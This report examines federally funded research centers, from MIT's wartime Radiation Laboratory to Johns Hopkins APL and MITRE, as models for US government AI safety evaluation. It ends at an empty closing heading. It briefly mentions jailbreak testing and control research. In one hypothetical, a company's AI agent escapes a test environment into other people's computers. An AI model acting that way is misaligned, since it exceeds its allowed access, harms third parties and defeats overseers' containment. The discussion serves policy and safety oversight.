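# Federally funded research centers descended from wartime laboratories as models for government AI safety work

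## What a federally funded research center is, and why it is proposed for AI safety

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a university, nonprofit or company runs for the US government under a long-term agreement with a federal agency. The agency sets the mission and provides nearly all the funding, while the contractor hires the staff and carries out the work. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is an FFRDC, and so is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built NASA's Perseverance rover. The model grew out of the Second World War, when the government contracted universities to do much of its urgent research. One of the largest of those projects was the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed microwave radar. Some policy researchers now want to use the same model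 for AI safety, the work of finding out what harm AI systems could do and how to prevent it.

Supporters of a federally funded research center for AI safety start from the government's difficulty in hiring experts. The government wants expert judgment about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but it builds no such models and pays civil-service salaries. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), reports that people fresh from a PhD who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government workers, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Some of the best researchers also own shares in private companies, which makes them even harder to hire into government.

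The government also needs judgment that outsiders can trust. The Commerce Department already has a small AI testing center, CAISSI, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, said that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this arrangement could let political staff alter or mute the center's findings. Others think a closer tie to the president might bring it money and attention.

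### Four ways for a government to get research done

The most direct option is for the government to run its own laboratory, staffed by civil servants. The agency then has full control, but it must also follow the pay scales and hiring rules that cause the staffing problem.

An agency can instead give a university a grant or buy research from a company by contract. Under the federal purchasing rules, now rewritten as *FAR Overhaul*, grants are for research the agency wants to encourage for a wider public benefit, and contracts are for work the government will use directly. Researchers on a grant usually choose the question, so an official who needs a specific question answered by a deadline may not get that answer. A commercial contract gives the agency more say over the task, but the company may have other customers and products of its own. A firm that sells AI systems, or depends on an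 AI developer for its income, has a stake in how those systems are judged, which purchasing officials call an organizational conflict of interest.

The fourth way is a laboratory that an outside body runs for the government year after year. "Contract laboratory" is the older and broader name, and the FFRDC is its best-defined legal form. Federal purchasing rules require an FFRDC to serve a special long-term research need that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. The agency that establishes, funds and reviews the center is its sponsor. The sponsor and the center set out the mission and terms in a renewable agreement that lasts at most five years. The center gets access to government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not see, including trade secrets. In exchange, it may not use that access to compete with private firms, and it must stay free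 of organizational conflicts of interest.

An FFRDC is formally a series of short agreements, but its relationship with its sponsor can last for decades. Gallo's (2026) report for the Congressional Research Service, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, gives the example of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which has operated under the same contract since 1964. The rules encourage long ties because continuity helps a center attract good people and learn what its sponsor needs. FFRDCs are also attractive because they are free from civil-service rules. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* explains that the department deliberately keeps these centers outside government so that their managers have the flexibility to recruit and keep scientists, engineers and analysts.

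A university-affiliated research center (UARC) resembles a federally funded research center. It too has a long-term sponsor and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest, but it must belong to a university, must include education in its mission, and has more freedom to compete for other work. All 15 UARCs have Defense Department sponsors. In FY2024 federal agencies committed $2.18 billion in research money to UARCs, including $1.29 billion to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development*.

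People often call a whole organization an FFRDC when only part of it has that status. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, runs four FFRDCs and also does other work. MITRE, a nonprofit engineering corporation, runs six, for sponsors ranging from the Pentagon to the Internal Revenue Service (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*, 2026). The legal limits on competing for federal contracts apply to the center but not to its parent organization.

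### The three official types

The government sorts FFRDCs into three types, using definitions that the Defense Department wrote.

A research and development laboratory invents and builds new technology, usually as far as a working prototype, and then passes it on to industry. Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Defense Department, is one example. Of the 41 FFRDCs, 26 are of this type, including all 16 that the Department of Energy sponsors.

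A study and analysis center gives advice, typically in a report, on what a policy would cost, whether a strategy makes sense or which of several options is best. The nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses operates one of the ten centers of this type, the Systems and Analyses Center in Alexandria, Virginia, for the Defense Department.

The remaining five are systems engineering and integration centers. Systems engineering means specifying, fitting together and testing the parts that others build for a large system. An air defense network, for instance, needs radars, computers and radio links from many suppliers, and somebody has to write down what each part must do and check that the whole network works. MITRE's National Security Engineering Center in McLean, Virginia, does this work for the Defense Department.

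Research centers that give advice cost less to run than those that develop hardware. In FY2025 the Systems and Analyses Center spent $248 million on research and development, while Lincoln Laboratory and the National Security Engineering Center each spent $1.5 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026).

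### How large the system is

Gallo counts 12 federal agencies that sponsored or co-sponsored the 41 FFRDCs in February 2026. The centers performed over $31 billion of federally funded research and development in FY2024. Their share of all federally funded research and development was 5% in FY1953, 12% in FY1988 and 17% in FY2024. A little of the latest growth comes from a reporting change. In FY2024, Idaho National Laboratory began to count nearly all of its work as research, and its reported total rose by $964 million in one year. Basic research fell from 38% of the centers' federally funded work in FY2007 to 21% in FY2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%.

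In FY2025 the Department of Energy supplied 58% of the centers' federal research money and the Defense Department 23%. Sandia National Laboratories alone, which does engineering for nuclear weapons, spent $4.7 billion. The $31 billion total shows that the federal government knows how to run such centers on a large scale, but most of that knowledge lies outside the Commerce Department, where CAISSI sits. Commerce is one of several co-sponsors of a MITRE center that modernizes government computer systems. It is the sole sponsor of only one FFRDC, a cybersecurity center also run by MITRE, which spent just under $30 million.

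### What government AI safety work would include

Much of the work would consist of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. In October 2026, for example, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that it made in partnership with CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemical applications, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other evaluations test the safeguards, for instance by trying "jailbreaks", which are prompts worded to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

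Testing doesn't fix the faults it finds, so a center would also research how to make models reliable. The Federation of American Scientists lists three kinds of research. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Robustness research tries to build models that keep working properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Control research looks for ways to limit the damage an AI system can do if it misbehaves.

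A federally funded center could develop standard methods for testing AI models. If two laboratories test the same model in different ways and get different results, a buyer or a regulator learns little from either. Agreed methods of measurement would make the results comparable. The center could also advise officials in an emergency. If a company discovered that one of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into somebody else's computers, officials would need people who already knew the technology and could tell them within hours how serious the incident was and what to do next.

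These jobs resemble the work of different official types of center. Reliability research is like the work of a research and development laboratory, and emergency advice is like that of a study and analysis center. Evaluation is closest to the work of a systems engineering center, which tests what other organizations have built. The proposals differ accordingly. The National AI Laboratory would be a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department, whereas the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that existing defense centers, including Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's, serve as outside assessors.

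None of this work requires a center to build a frontier model. The National AI Laboratory proposal puts the cost of creating an industry-scale model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Experiments on models that companies have already trained would need computing worth millions of dollars a year, but the saving depends on access to those models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement in which participating developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The order does not publicly define that term, and the threshold, which concerns a model's hacking ability, is classified.

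### A short family tree

The institutions in this history belong to two wartime lines, both of which began under the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a government research organization.

- **The Radiation Laboratory (1940–1945)** was the NDRC's largest single enterprise. Its director, DuBridge, in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, described it as a "quasi-governmental agency". At its height it employed nearly 4,000 people, according to MIT News, and it closed on December 31, 1945.
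- **The Research Laboratory of Electronics (1946)** carried on the Radiation Laboratory's basic research at MIT. In March 1946 a joint committee of the armed services gave it its first research contract, along with surplus wartime equipment, as MIT News recounts in *Lab's funding stemmed from postwar government contract*. It is neither an FFRDC nor a UARC.
- **Lincoln Laboratory (1951)** began as Project Lincoln, an air defense program under MIT's management. The Air Force, Army and Navy signed its charter on July 26, 1951, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Gallo places its origin in the Second World War, which is true only of its ancestor, the Radiation Laboratory.
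- **MITRE (1958)** split off from Lincoln Laboratory to continue the systems engineering of the air defense network, because that job had come to look out of place in a university. MITRE dates its incorporation as a nonprofit to July 21, 1958. Its first technical director, Robert Everett, came over with 485 other Lincoln employees.
- **The Applied Physics Laboratory (1942)** has a separate root. It began under Johns Hopkins University with work on the proximity fuze, a device that sets off a shell when it comes near its target, and owes nothing to the Radiation Laboratory. It is now a UARC.

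One question for AI safety is whether a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) can take direction from the government and still be honest with it. The federal government supplies 98% of the research money that FFRDCs spend. Each center must be objective and independent, and must also disclose its affairs fully to the agency that decides whether to renew its agreement. A sponsor that disliked a center's findings could order less work the next year instead of suppressing them.

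It is also unclear whether a center can do good work on a technology it does not own. The Radiation Laboratory's staff designed almost half of the radar deployed in the war, and they could judge a radar set because they had built so many. A center for AI safety would study models owned by private companies, and without a legal right of access, it would see only what those companies chose to show.

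## The wartime research contract, 1940–1945

In early 1940 the US government had very little experience paying outsiders to do research. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and former vice president of MIT, wanted to put civilian scientists to work on weapons before the country entered the war. He took a one-page proposal to President Roosevelt in June, and on June 27 the government created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) with Bush as its chairman. Its members included the presidents of MIT, Harvard and Bell Telephone Laboratories, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy.

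A year later Roosevelt folded the committee into a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also led. The OSRD added medical research, spent more on turning research into working equipment, and received its own funds from Congress. The NDRC now recommended projects and contractors, and Bush made the final decision. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) counts more than 2,500 contracts and $536 million of spending by mid-1946. The agency had only about 1,500 people at its peak because universities and companies did the research.

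### Why Bush bought research instead of running laboratories

The order that created the NDRC allowed it to do its own research as well as to hire others. At their first meeting, on July 2, 1940, the members chose to contract the work out.

*Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of the OSRD, explains why the existing government laboratories were inadequate. The Army and Navy had several, but in wartime the demand for routine testing threatened to crowd out their research. Few outstanding scientists had joined them in peacetime, because industry and universities offered better pay and more freedom. Bush also objected to how the armed services managed research, and told Congress in January 1945 that research and procurement (the buying of weapons) were basically incompatible. Procurement officers need standard designs and steady deliveries, and new inventions disrupt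 both.

Drafting the scientists would have put them under military command. Baxter thought a chain of command suited military operations and the production of standard equipment, but not scientific work, which depends on discussion. Germany drafted thousands of scientists and sent several thousand of them back to laboratories in 1943, too late to make much difference.

Baxter was writing for the OSRD, and his account of the enemy's blunders makes the American system look good. But the contracts did attract the people Bush wanted. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, as ranked in a standard directory. The form of the contract was not the only reason. Scientists also saw a common enemy, and after Pearl Harbor nearly all of them had friends or relatives in the forces.

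Bush originally planned to leave scientists on their own campuses instead of gathering them in large central laboratories, which pleased the scientists and their university presidents. The NDRC's chemists followed this plan for months, until the work grew too large for them to keep one another informed through visits and meetings. Radar and rockets needed central laboratories from the start because researchers had to work near airfields or firing ranges. The Radiation Laboratory, which later became the best-known example of Bush's use of universities, was therefore an exception to his original plan.

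### The contract, clause by clause

The NDRC approved an agreement with MIT for the Radiation Laboratory on October 25, 1940, with initial funding of $455,000. By the end of the war, the government had spent about $100 million on the laboratory. The contract number on the laboratory's last technical report is OEMsr-262.

An NDRC contract named a problem for the contractor to investigate and report on by a certain date, whereas an ordinary government purchase specifies a product. Irvin Stewart, the committee's executive secretary, later explained that the NDRC stated the objective in general terms and did not try to dictate the method. In one such clause, quoted in the Court of Claims patent case *Mine Safety Appliances Company and United Tanks, Inc. v. the United States* (1966), the University of Southern California agreed to "conduct studies and experimental investigations in aviation physiology".

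One episode in Baxter's history shows how much freedom this left researchers. In October 1940 the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in its aviators' breathing equipment. The chemist Linus Pauling looked for a physical property that sets oxygen apart from other common gases. Magnets attract oxygen much more strongly, and he designed a successful instrument on that principle. A contract that specified an improved version of an existing gauge would probably not have led to this design.

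The laboratory at MIT worked on microwave radar, which uses radio waves a few centimeters long. It began with three projects: a radar set small enough for night fighters, a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system for aircraft. Under the wartime research contract, the government chose the problem, as in a commercial contract today, but let the scientists decide how to solve it, as with a grant.

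Contracts ran for short periods, often six months, with an informal understanding that the NDRC would extend them if the work went well. The committee could review a project within a week, and then sent a letter of intent. Contractors nearly always started work based on that letter, weeks or months before they signed a contract, so they had to trust that the money would come. MIT's researchers began in November 1940, several months before the university and the NDRC finished the contract.

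That trust exposed MIT to financial risk in July 1941, when Congress was late in passing its annual spending bills and the laboratory faced a gap in its funding. MIT's trustees guaranteed the salaries of the laboratory's key staff up to half a million dollars. When that seemed too little, MIT's president, Karl Compton, persuaded John D. Rockefeller Jr. to personally guarantee another half million. The federal money soon arrived.

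The NDRC paid on a "no gain, no loss" basis. It covered a project's direct costs, such as wages and materials, plus a sum for overhead, the project's share of general expenses such as buildings and administration. At first it set overhead at 50% of labor costs for universities and 100% for companies. The committee later lowered the rate for universities that held many contracts and asked companies to account for their actual overhead.

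These flat rates saved time but were often wrong. After the war, the OSRD's accountants reviewed the largest contractors and found that about half had received too much for overhead, about 10% had received too little, and only 40% had broken even, as the rule intended.

The NDRC's first patent clause let the government alone decide who would own an invention and who could use it. Several companies refused to sign. They had spent years and large sums of their own money on the same technology, and they feared the government might license an invention to a competitor and deny them a license.

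After long negotiations the NDRC wrote a second version, known as the "long form." It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and gave the government a permanent, royalty-free license to make and use the invention for national defense. The NDRC had asked for a license that covered all government uses, but the companies refused. If a contractor chose not to file for a patent, the government could file instead, and the contractor could still use the invention for free. Nearly all industrial contractors signed the long form.

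Universities that ran big laboratories, including MIT, signed the "short form", a version of the original clause. It presumed that the government owned the inventions, on the grounds that the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff. The companies got better terms partly because they owned knowledge that the government needed and could not quickly get elsewhere, which gave them bargaining power.

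Nobody could start work for the NDRC until government investigators had checked their background. New staff also took an oath and signed a statement that they had read the Espionage Act. NDRC employees and contractors at every level could see secret information only if they needed it for their own duties. After Bush handed the atomic bomb contracts to the Army in 1943, only he and two other members of his agency had clearance for the project.

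**Reports and termination.** A final report was the only thing every contractor had to deliver. Stratton and Hill submitted the last one under OEMsr-262, *Final Report* (1946), on June 30, 1946. It had 71 pages and a distribution list of 220 numbered copies, including some for Army and Navy laboratories. Because contracts had short terms, the government could easily end one by letting it run out. That gave the NDRC a great deal of power over the Radiation Laboratory, at least on paper. In practice, the armed services wanted radar so badly that the laboratory had little to fear.

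### Who decided what at the Radiation Laboratory

The Microwave Committee, a section of the NDRC, decided to create the laboratory. Its head, Alfred Loomis, was a wealthy financier and physicist who ran a private laboratory at his home. In September 1940 a British mission had brought over the cavity magnetron, a powerful new source of microwaves. Over three weeks the committee and its British guests worked out the basic structure of a radar program, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The committee then voted to put the laboratory at MIT. The university had a few scientists with microwave experience and could attract more, and it was close to the sea and Boston's airport.

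The people who made that choice had a stake in it. Karl Compton was president of MIT and also headed the NDRC division that included the Microwave Committee. According to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, he had doubts about hosting the laboratory and took no part in the formal decision. The committee also included representatives of General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which went on to manufacture radar. Raytheon, which Bush had helped start while he taught at MIT, did too. Bush and Compton also sat on the board of Research Corporation, a foundation whose subsidiary built $12 million worth of experimental radar equipment for the government without profit. Anyone setting up an FFRDC today would have to deal with such ties as conflicts of interest. In 1940, so few people understood microwaves that a committee without such ties would have known much less about the subject.

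Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, ran the laboratory. He met weekly with a steering committee of division heads, who set priorities and left the details to the research groups. MIT managed the buildings, security and accounts but had little say in the science. At the end of the war, only one MIT professor sat on the steering committee, and the staff came from 69 academic institutions. The contract therefore protected the technical independence of the laboratory's scientists more than that of MIT, which had signed it.

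The Army and Navy, as the users, had several ways to influence the work. Both kept liaison offices at the laboratory, and by early 1945 about fifty officers visited on an average day. From August 1942, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also had a radar subcommittee, with Compton as chairman and DuBridge as a member. It considered possible future operations, such as a landing in North Africa, and worked out what radar each would need. DuBridge then took its conclusions back to his steering committee.

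The laboratory also acted on its own initiative. DuBridge later wrote that its staff studied the course of the war, tried to foresee what the forces would need, and often had to work hard to persuade the military to accept a new radar set. The services could refuse, and they asked for help most readily in new fields such as microwave radar, where they had no established designs to defend. The Army's Ordnance Department, by contrast, showed little interest in the NDRC's help with tanks.

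Companies did most of the manufacturing. The laboratory sent staff to their factories, and the companies sent engineers to Cambridge to work on prototypes. When the armed forces needed a few sets quickly, the laboratory and Research Corporation's model shop built them. The model shop also made experimental parts that went back to the laboratory for more tests.

The laboratory was, as DuBridge called it, "quasi-governmental". Its staff handled military secrets, helped plan future operations, used Army and Navy aircraft for tests, and went to the front to install equipment. But they were employees of MIT, which could hire them without following civil-service rules. MIT tied the salaries of academics on leave to what their own universities had paid them, and offered more to recruits from industry. By 1942 the differences in pay were so large that administrators, worried about morale, authorized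 merit raises.

Civilian status also left the younger men subject to the draft. In the spring of 1944 the head of the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the laboratory. Compton protested to the War Department that morale had reached "an all-time low", and the laboratory kept the men only after Bush intervened.

Looking back in 1968, Bush called independence the essential element of the OSRD, meaning that its scientists worked closely with the military but outside its control. The research contract only partly explains this independence. The OSRD also reported directly to the president, who did not interfere, and scientists ran it at every level. When DuBridge's staff disagreed with an admiral, their pay came from an agency outside the Navy's and Army's budgets. A laboratory with the same contract but a military sponsor would have been less independent.

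### Objections at the time

Critics worried about how few institutions received the money. Ten states accounted for 90% of the NDRC's spending, and MIT alone received about 23% of everything the OSRD spent on research. The NDRC's leaders had expected this criticism. In guidelines, they instructed staff to spread the work where they could but to put speed and quality first, which favored institutions that already had the people and equipment. Stewart argued that new weapons took years to reach the battlefield, so the committee could not wait for weaker institutions to catch up. This is a good argument in an emergency, but it weakens the longer a program lasts.

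Supporters of Roosevelt's New Deal, who already distrusted big business, also objected to the patent terms, which let companies own inventions the public had paid for. Bush replied that the companies would not take part on any other terms, and that a free license for defense was all the government needed to fight the war. He was probably right about the companies, since several had refused to sign. He didn't address what would happen after the war, when a company could charge other parts of the government for using an invention that federal money had helped produce.

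*The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (2011) describes how Bush became disappointed with the partnership he had built between science and government. It expanded without control, and civilian oversight of it failed. The article traces that failure to the same methods that had let Bush mobilize scientists so quickly.

### What the contracts did for later invention

The research produced roughly 3,000 patents, which economists have used to measure how the wartime money affected the places that received it. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) compiled data on all OSRD-funded inventions and tracked invention in different parts of the country after the war. They found that the wartime research set off clusters of technology firms and inventors, and that high-tech entrepreneurship and employment rose in the same places. The effects lasted until at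 least the 1970s. Boston and Silicon Valley were among the regions that gained, according to *Crisis Innovation*, a summary of this research from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

One possible explanation for the long-run gains is that the federal government kept funding the same places. Gross and Sampat found that the gains did not seem to depend on how many government-funded patents a place produced after the war. They think it more likely that the clusters grew because inventors and firms attracted more inventors and firms, but they call this evidence preliminary. Patents are also an imperfect measure of postwar federal funding, because much defense research never leads to a patent.

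These findings make the complaint about concentration look more serious than it did in 1945. If a wartime contract could benefit a region for decades, the regions left out missed those long-term gains as well as the research money.

The patent records provide much less evidence about whether the contract itself was well designed. The OSRD picked strong institutions, so some of those places might have pulled ahead anyway. Comparing regions can reduce that doubt but not remove it. The regions that gained also received money and contracts together, so the patent records can't show whether the same money would have done as well in government laboratories. Patents also don't measure whether the research helped to win the war, which was its purpose.

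Gross and Sampat warn against copying the wartime model too freely, although policymakers have invoked it for problems as different as clean energy and artificial intelligence. The OSRD could mostly apply existing basic science. It also had one main customer, the military, which was willing to change its practices to use new equipment.

### Closing down

The OSRD was an emergency agency, and its leaders dismantled it after the war. Bush thought its temporary staff had been one of its strengths, because they could take chances that permanent officials could not. By January 1946, he wrote, most of the scientists had gone back to research and teaching.

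The contracts of Research Corporation's model shop ended on January 18, 1946, less than three weeks after the Radiation Laboratory closed, and the shop's employees left. One part of the laboratory stayed open because President Truman wanted basic research to continue. The NDRC's radar division set aside money to support that research at about a peacetime pace until June 30, 1946. Stratton and Hill, who ran this remnant at MIT, reported that the division had hoped a permanent agency would then take over the funding. No civilian agency did, and the Army Signal Corps, the Army Air Forces and the Navy agreed to share the cost equally. The OSRD lasted until December 31, 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

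## The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, from the proximity fuze to today

The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945, but the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), another large OSRD laboratory, stayed open. It had left the OSRD for a direct contract with the Navy about a year earlier, and it still works for the Navy today. APL began in 1940 as Section T, an NDRC group named after its chairman, Merle Tuve. Tuve was chief physicist at a laboratory of the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Bush was the institution's president, so one of the NDRC's first contracts went to his own staff. Berl's *In Defense of Freedom*, a history in APL's own journal, notes that little evidence remains of how the committee chose the project or why it went to Tuve.

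### A radio set inside a shell

In 1940, an anti-aircraft shell exploded either when it hit something or after a time that the gun crew set before firing. Direct hits on aircraft were rare, and a small timing error made the shell burst too far away to do damage. Tuve's group designed a fuze that sent out radio waves as the shell flew and detected the waves that a nearby aircraft reflected back. When the reflection was strong enough, the fuze released electricity stored in a condenser, which fired a detonator that set off the shell's normal fuze. This took a fraction of a second and happened within about 70 feet of the target, according to Defense Media Network's *The Creation of the Proximity Fuze*.

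British researchers had already built a rough version of a radio fuze. A later patent case credited one of them, William Butement, with the concept and Section T with making it work. The main difficulty was building a fuze that could survive being fired from a gun. Firing accelerated it at about 20,000 times the force of gravity, and radios of the time depended on fragile vacuum tubes. The fuze also needed a reliable battery and safety devices to prevent early explosions, and factories had to be able to make it in huge numbers.

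Section T began by testing whether the tubes could survive the shock. In one early trial, the staff attached a tube to a lead sphere and dropped it from the top of a building, and the tube survived a shock of 20,000 g. Within days the group had shown that a gun-fired radio was possible in principle. The physicist Cockcroft, a leader of the British mission that brought over the magnetron, also described the British fuze work to Tuve. Their conversation convinced Tuve that the electronics were feasible and that anti-aircraft shells should come first.

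The group spent much of 1941 testing handmade fuzes under increasingly realistic conditions, while tube manufacturers set up assembly lines. Late that year the success rate passed 50%, and the Navy authorized full production. Even a fuze that failed almost half the time was useful, because ships fired many shells at each attacker. On August 12, 1942, the cruiser USS *Cleveland* tried the fuze against pilotless target aircraft and quickly shot down two. The Navy's liaison officer, Commander Parsons, asked for a third and was furious that none was ready.

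Testing continued after production began. In October 1942 the factories made 500 fuzes a day, and the Navy flew 50 finished shells a day across the country to a proving ground in Virginia. Three of the laboratory's scientists received Navy commissions and went to the Pacific with the first 5,000 shells to teach the gun crews to use them. On January 5, 1943, the cruiser USS *Helena* became the first ship to shoot down a Japanese plane with the new fuze. Manufacturers had produced 22 million fuzes by the end of the war, according to Carnegie Science.

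Berl's best evidence that the fuze mattered comes from the defense of London against German V-1 flying bombs in 1944. About a quarter of the bombs got through over the whole summer, but only one in twenty did after shells with the new fuze arrived. In July, the British also moved their anti-aircraft guns from near the city to the Channel coast, where the crews could work more effectively, so the fuze explains only part of the improvement.

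### The move to Johns Hopkins

By early 1942 Section T had outgrown its quarters at the Carnegie Institution. In March the OSRD signed a contract with Johns Hopkins University, and the group moved into a building in Silver Spring, Maryland. Berl writes that Bush telephoned Isaiah Bowman, the university's president and an old acquaintance, who readily agreed. Johns Hopkins APL's *The Lab* says that Tuve, who had studied at the university, made the request. Either way, Johns Hopkins took on the laboratory as a favor to people it knew, without competing for it.

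The university appointed D. Luke Hopkins, a banker and vice chairman of its trustees, as its representative. Tuve continued to run the research and chose the name "Applied Physics Laboratory" because it revealed little about the work. He now reported directly to Bush, and Parsons was the link to the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons.

### Why the laboratory outlasted the war

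The laboratory had finished most of the fuze's development by the end of 1943. Its staff were now mainly checking the quality of mass-produced fuzes and adapting the design to other kinds of ammunition. To survive, the laboratory would need another job, and Tuve found one in a new threat to the Navy. German planes in the Mediterranean had begun to launch guided bombs at ships from high altitude. If the Germans learned to launch the bombs from beyond the range of anti-aircraft guns, even a perfect fuze would be useless against the planes.

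Tuve's staff studied the problem in 1944 and recommended a guided missile that could shoot down the planes before they launched their bombs. They thought they could build a slower missile, but rejected it because it would be of little use. The faster one would need to fly at about twice the speed of sound and reach targets more than 20 miles away. It would use a ramjet, an engine that uses its forward speed to compress incoming air, so a large rocket would have to get the missile moving first. Nobody had a working ramjet for such a missile, or controls that could steer it at that speed.

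In October 1944 Tuve told the Navy that an experienced team could work on the problem for two years for about $10 million. He expected the work to produce either a missile of limited use or strong evidence that no country could build one soon, and he argued that the Navy needed to know either way. The Navy accepted, and stated in its formal order of January 1945 that nobody could guarantee or accurately predict the results. It was willing to pay for research that might fail, as the OSRD had been.

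The laboratory also needed a new contract, because Bush planned to dismantle the OSRD soon after Germany's defeat. On October 20, 1944, Hopkins wrote to the university's trustees, who were unsure about leaving the OSRD, to explain the Navy's offer. He said the contract would be very similar to the old one and would leave the university in charge of the technical work. He added that other Navy bureaus and parts of the Army were watching because they also needed a way to continue research after the war.

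These events suggest that APL outlasted the Radiation Laboratory because it already had another sponsor when the OSRD shut down, and that sponsor badly wanted APL to finish a project. The Radiation Laboratory had produced radar for all the armed services, and no single service had taken responsibility for the laboratory.

The new contract removed one of the protections scientists had under the OSRD. The Navy was now both the laboratory's customer and its funder, and the Navy's representative no longer worked under Bush. Berl reports that the laboratory's daily operations barely changed. But Tuve and the Navy agreed about missiles, so this does not show what would have happened if they had disagreed.

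In 1948 the Army asked Johns Hopkins to run its Operations Research Office, which studied military problems, partly because of the university's experience with APL. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995) reports that the relationship ended in 1961, when the Army wanted to remove the office's director, Ellis Johnson, and the university refused. They agreed to end the contract, and the Army transferred the staff and research program to a new corporation, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), whose initials one senior employee joked stood for "Relax and Cooperate". The university could not stop the Army from taking the work elsewhere.

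### A secret laboratory at a university

Johns Hopkins University justified the 1944 contract to its trustees as a contribution to winning the war, defending the country and securing peace afterward. It said the commitment would last at least until Japan's defeat. In October 1945, after Japan's surrender, Navy Secretary James Forrestal wrote to Isaiah Bowman, the university's president, about extending the contract. Forrestal called the work vital to national security and said the extension would give the laboratory time to adjust to peace. He also praised an arrangement that put research under technical experts "associated with, but not directly a part of, the Navy".

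Both men wanted the laboratory to continue and argued for a few more years of work. Neither explained why a university should run a secret weapons laboratory indefinitely. The laboratory's distance from campus probably made the question easier to avoid. It began in Silver Spring and in 1954 broke ground on a site in then-rural Howard County, Maryland. By 2000 that site covered 365 acres, according to *The APL Campus* (Hagler, Loesch and colleagues, 2000).

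Other universities were less willing to accept secret research. The Office of Technology Assessment describes protests at Princeton, Columbia and Michigan in the 1960s and a growing view that classified work did not belong in a place of open inquiry. Universities ran ten of the Defense Department's 16 research centers in 1968 and two of its ten by 1995.

Johns Hopkins can now also cite teaching as a reason to keep the laboratory. APL reports that it hosts 14 of the 23 programs in the university's Engineering for Professionals school, which began as in-house training for the laboratory's employees. It also provides secure rooms and classified training for some courses. The teaching began after the decision to keep the laboratory, so it can't have been the original reason.

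### On and off the federal list

For its first two decades, APL was a contract laboratory. In the 1960s it appeared on the government's list of federal contract research centers, which officials renamed FFRDCs in 1967. Congress, worried about the centers' growth, limited how much the Defense Department could spend at the listed centers, and the limit did not keep up with inflation.

In June 1976 the department sent Congress a plan to cut its centers from nine to six, partly by removing the Applied Physics Laboratory. The Office of Technology Assessment counts two laboratories of that name, one of which left the list in 1975 and the other near the end of 1977, but it doesn't identify which was the Johns Hopkins laboratory. The Johns Hopkins laboratory had therefore left by the end of 1977. The government kept giving both laboratories contracts, so the department could tell Congress that it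 had fewer centers without losing the laboratories' work.

APL then had no special legal category until 1996, when the Defense Department made it a UARC, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. The table compares UARCs with FFRDCs, drawing on Gallo and the Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010).

| | UARC | FFRDC |
|---|---|---|
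| **University tie** | It must be part of a university or college. | A university, another nonprofit or a company can run it. |
| **Education** | Education must be part of its mission. | It has no duty to teach. |
| **Right to compete** | It can usually compete for science and technology work. It generally can't bid against industry for development or production work that uses expertise it built up under its noncompetitive contracts. | It can't use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. |
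| **Oversight** | The military service or defense agency that sponsors it oversees its contracts and reviews it about every five years. | At a defense center, the sponsor must also approve every piece of work before it goes on contract. |
| **Limit on size** | The 2010 plan sets no staff-year ceiling, but the Pentagon's research chief can impose limits. | Congress sets a staff-year ceiling, a yearly cap on the technical staff time that the Defense Department can buy from its centers. |

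The last two rows matter most for APL's growth. A UARC's sponsor can't turn away work from elsewhere in the Defense Department without a good reason, and the UARC plan sets no ceiling that would force a choice between customers. An FFRDC for AI safety would be easier for its sponsor to control, but a defense FFRDC could reach its ceiling if demand rose suddenly. The UARC plan covers only the Defense Department, so the Commerce Department could not use it to set up a center.

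### The laboratory today

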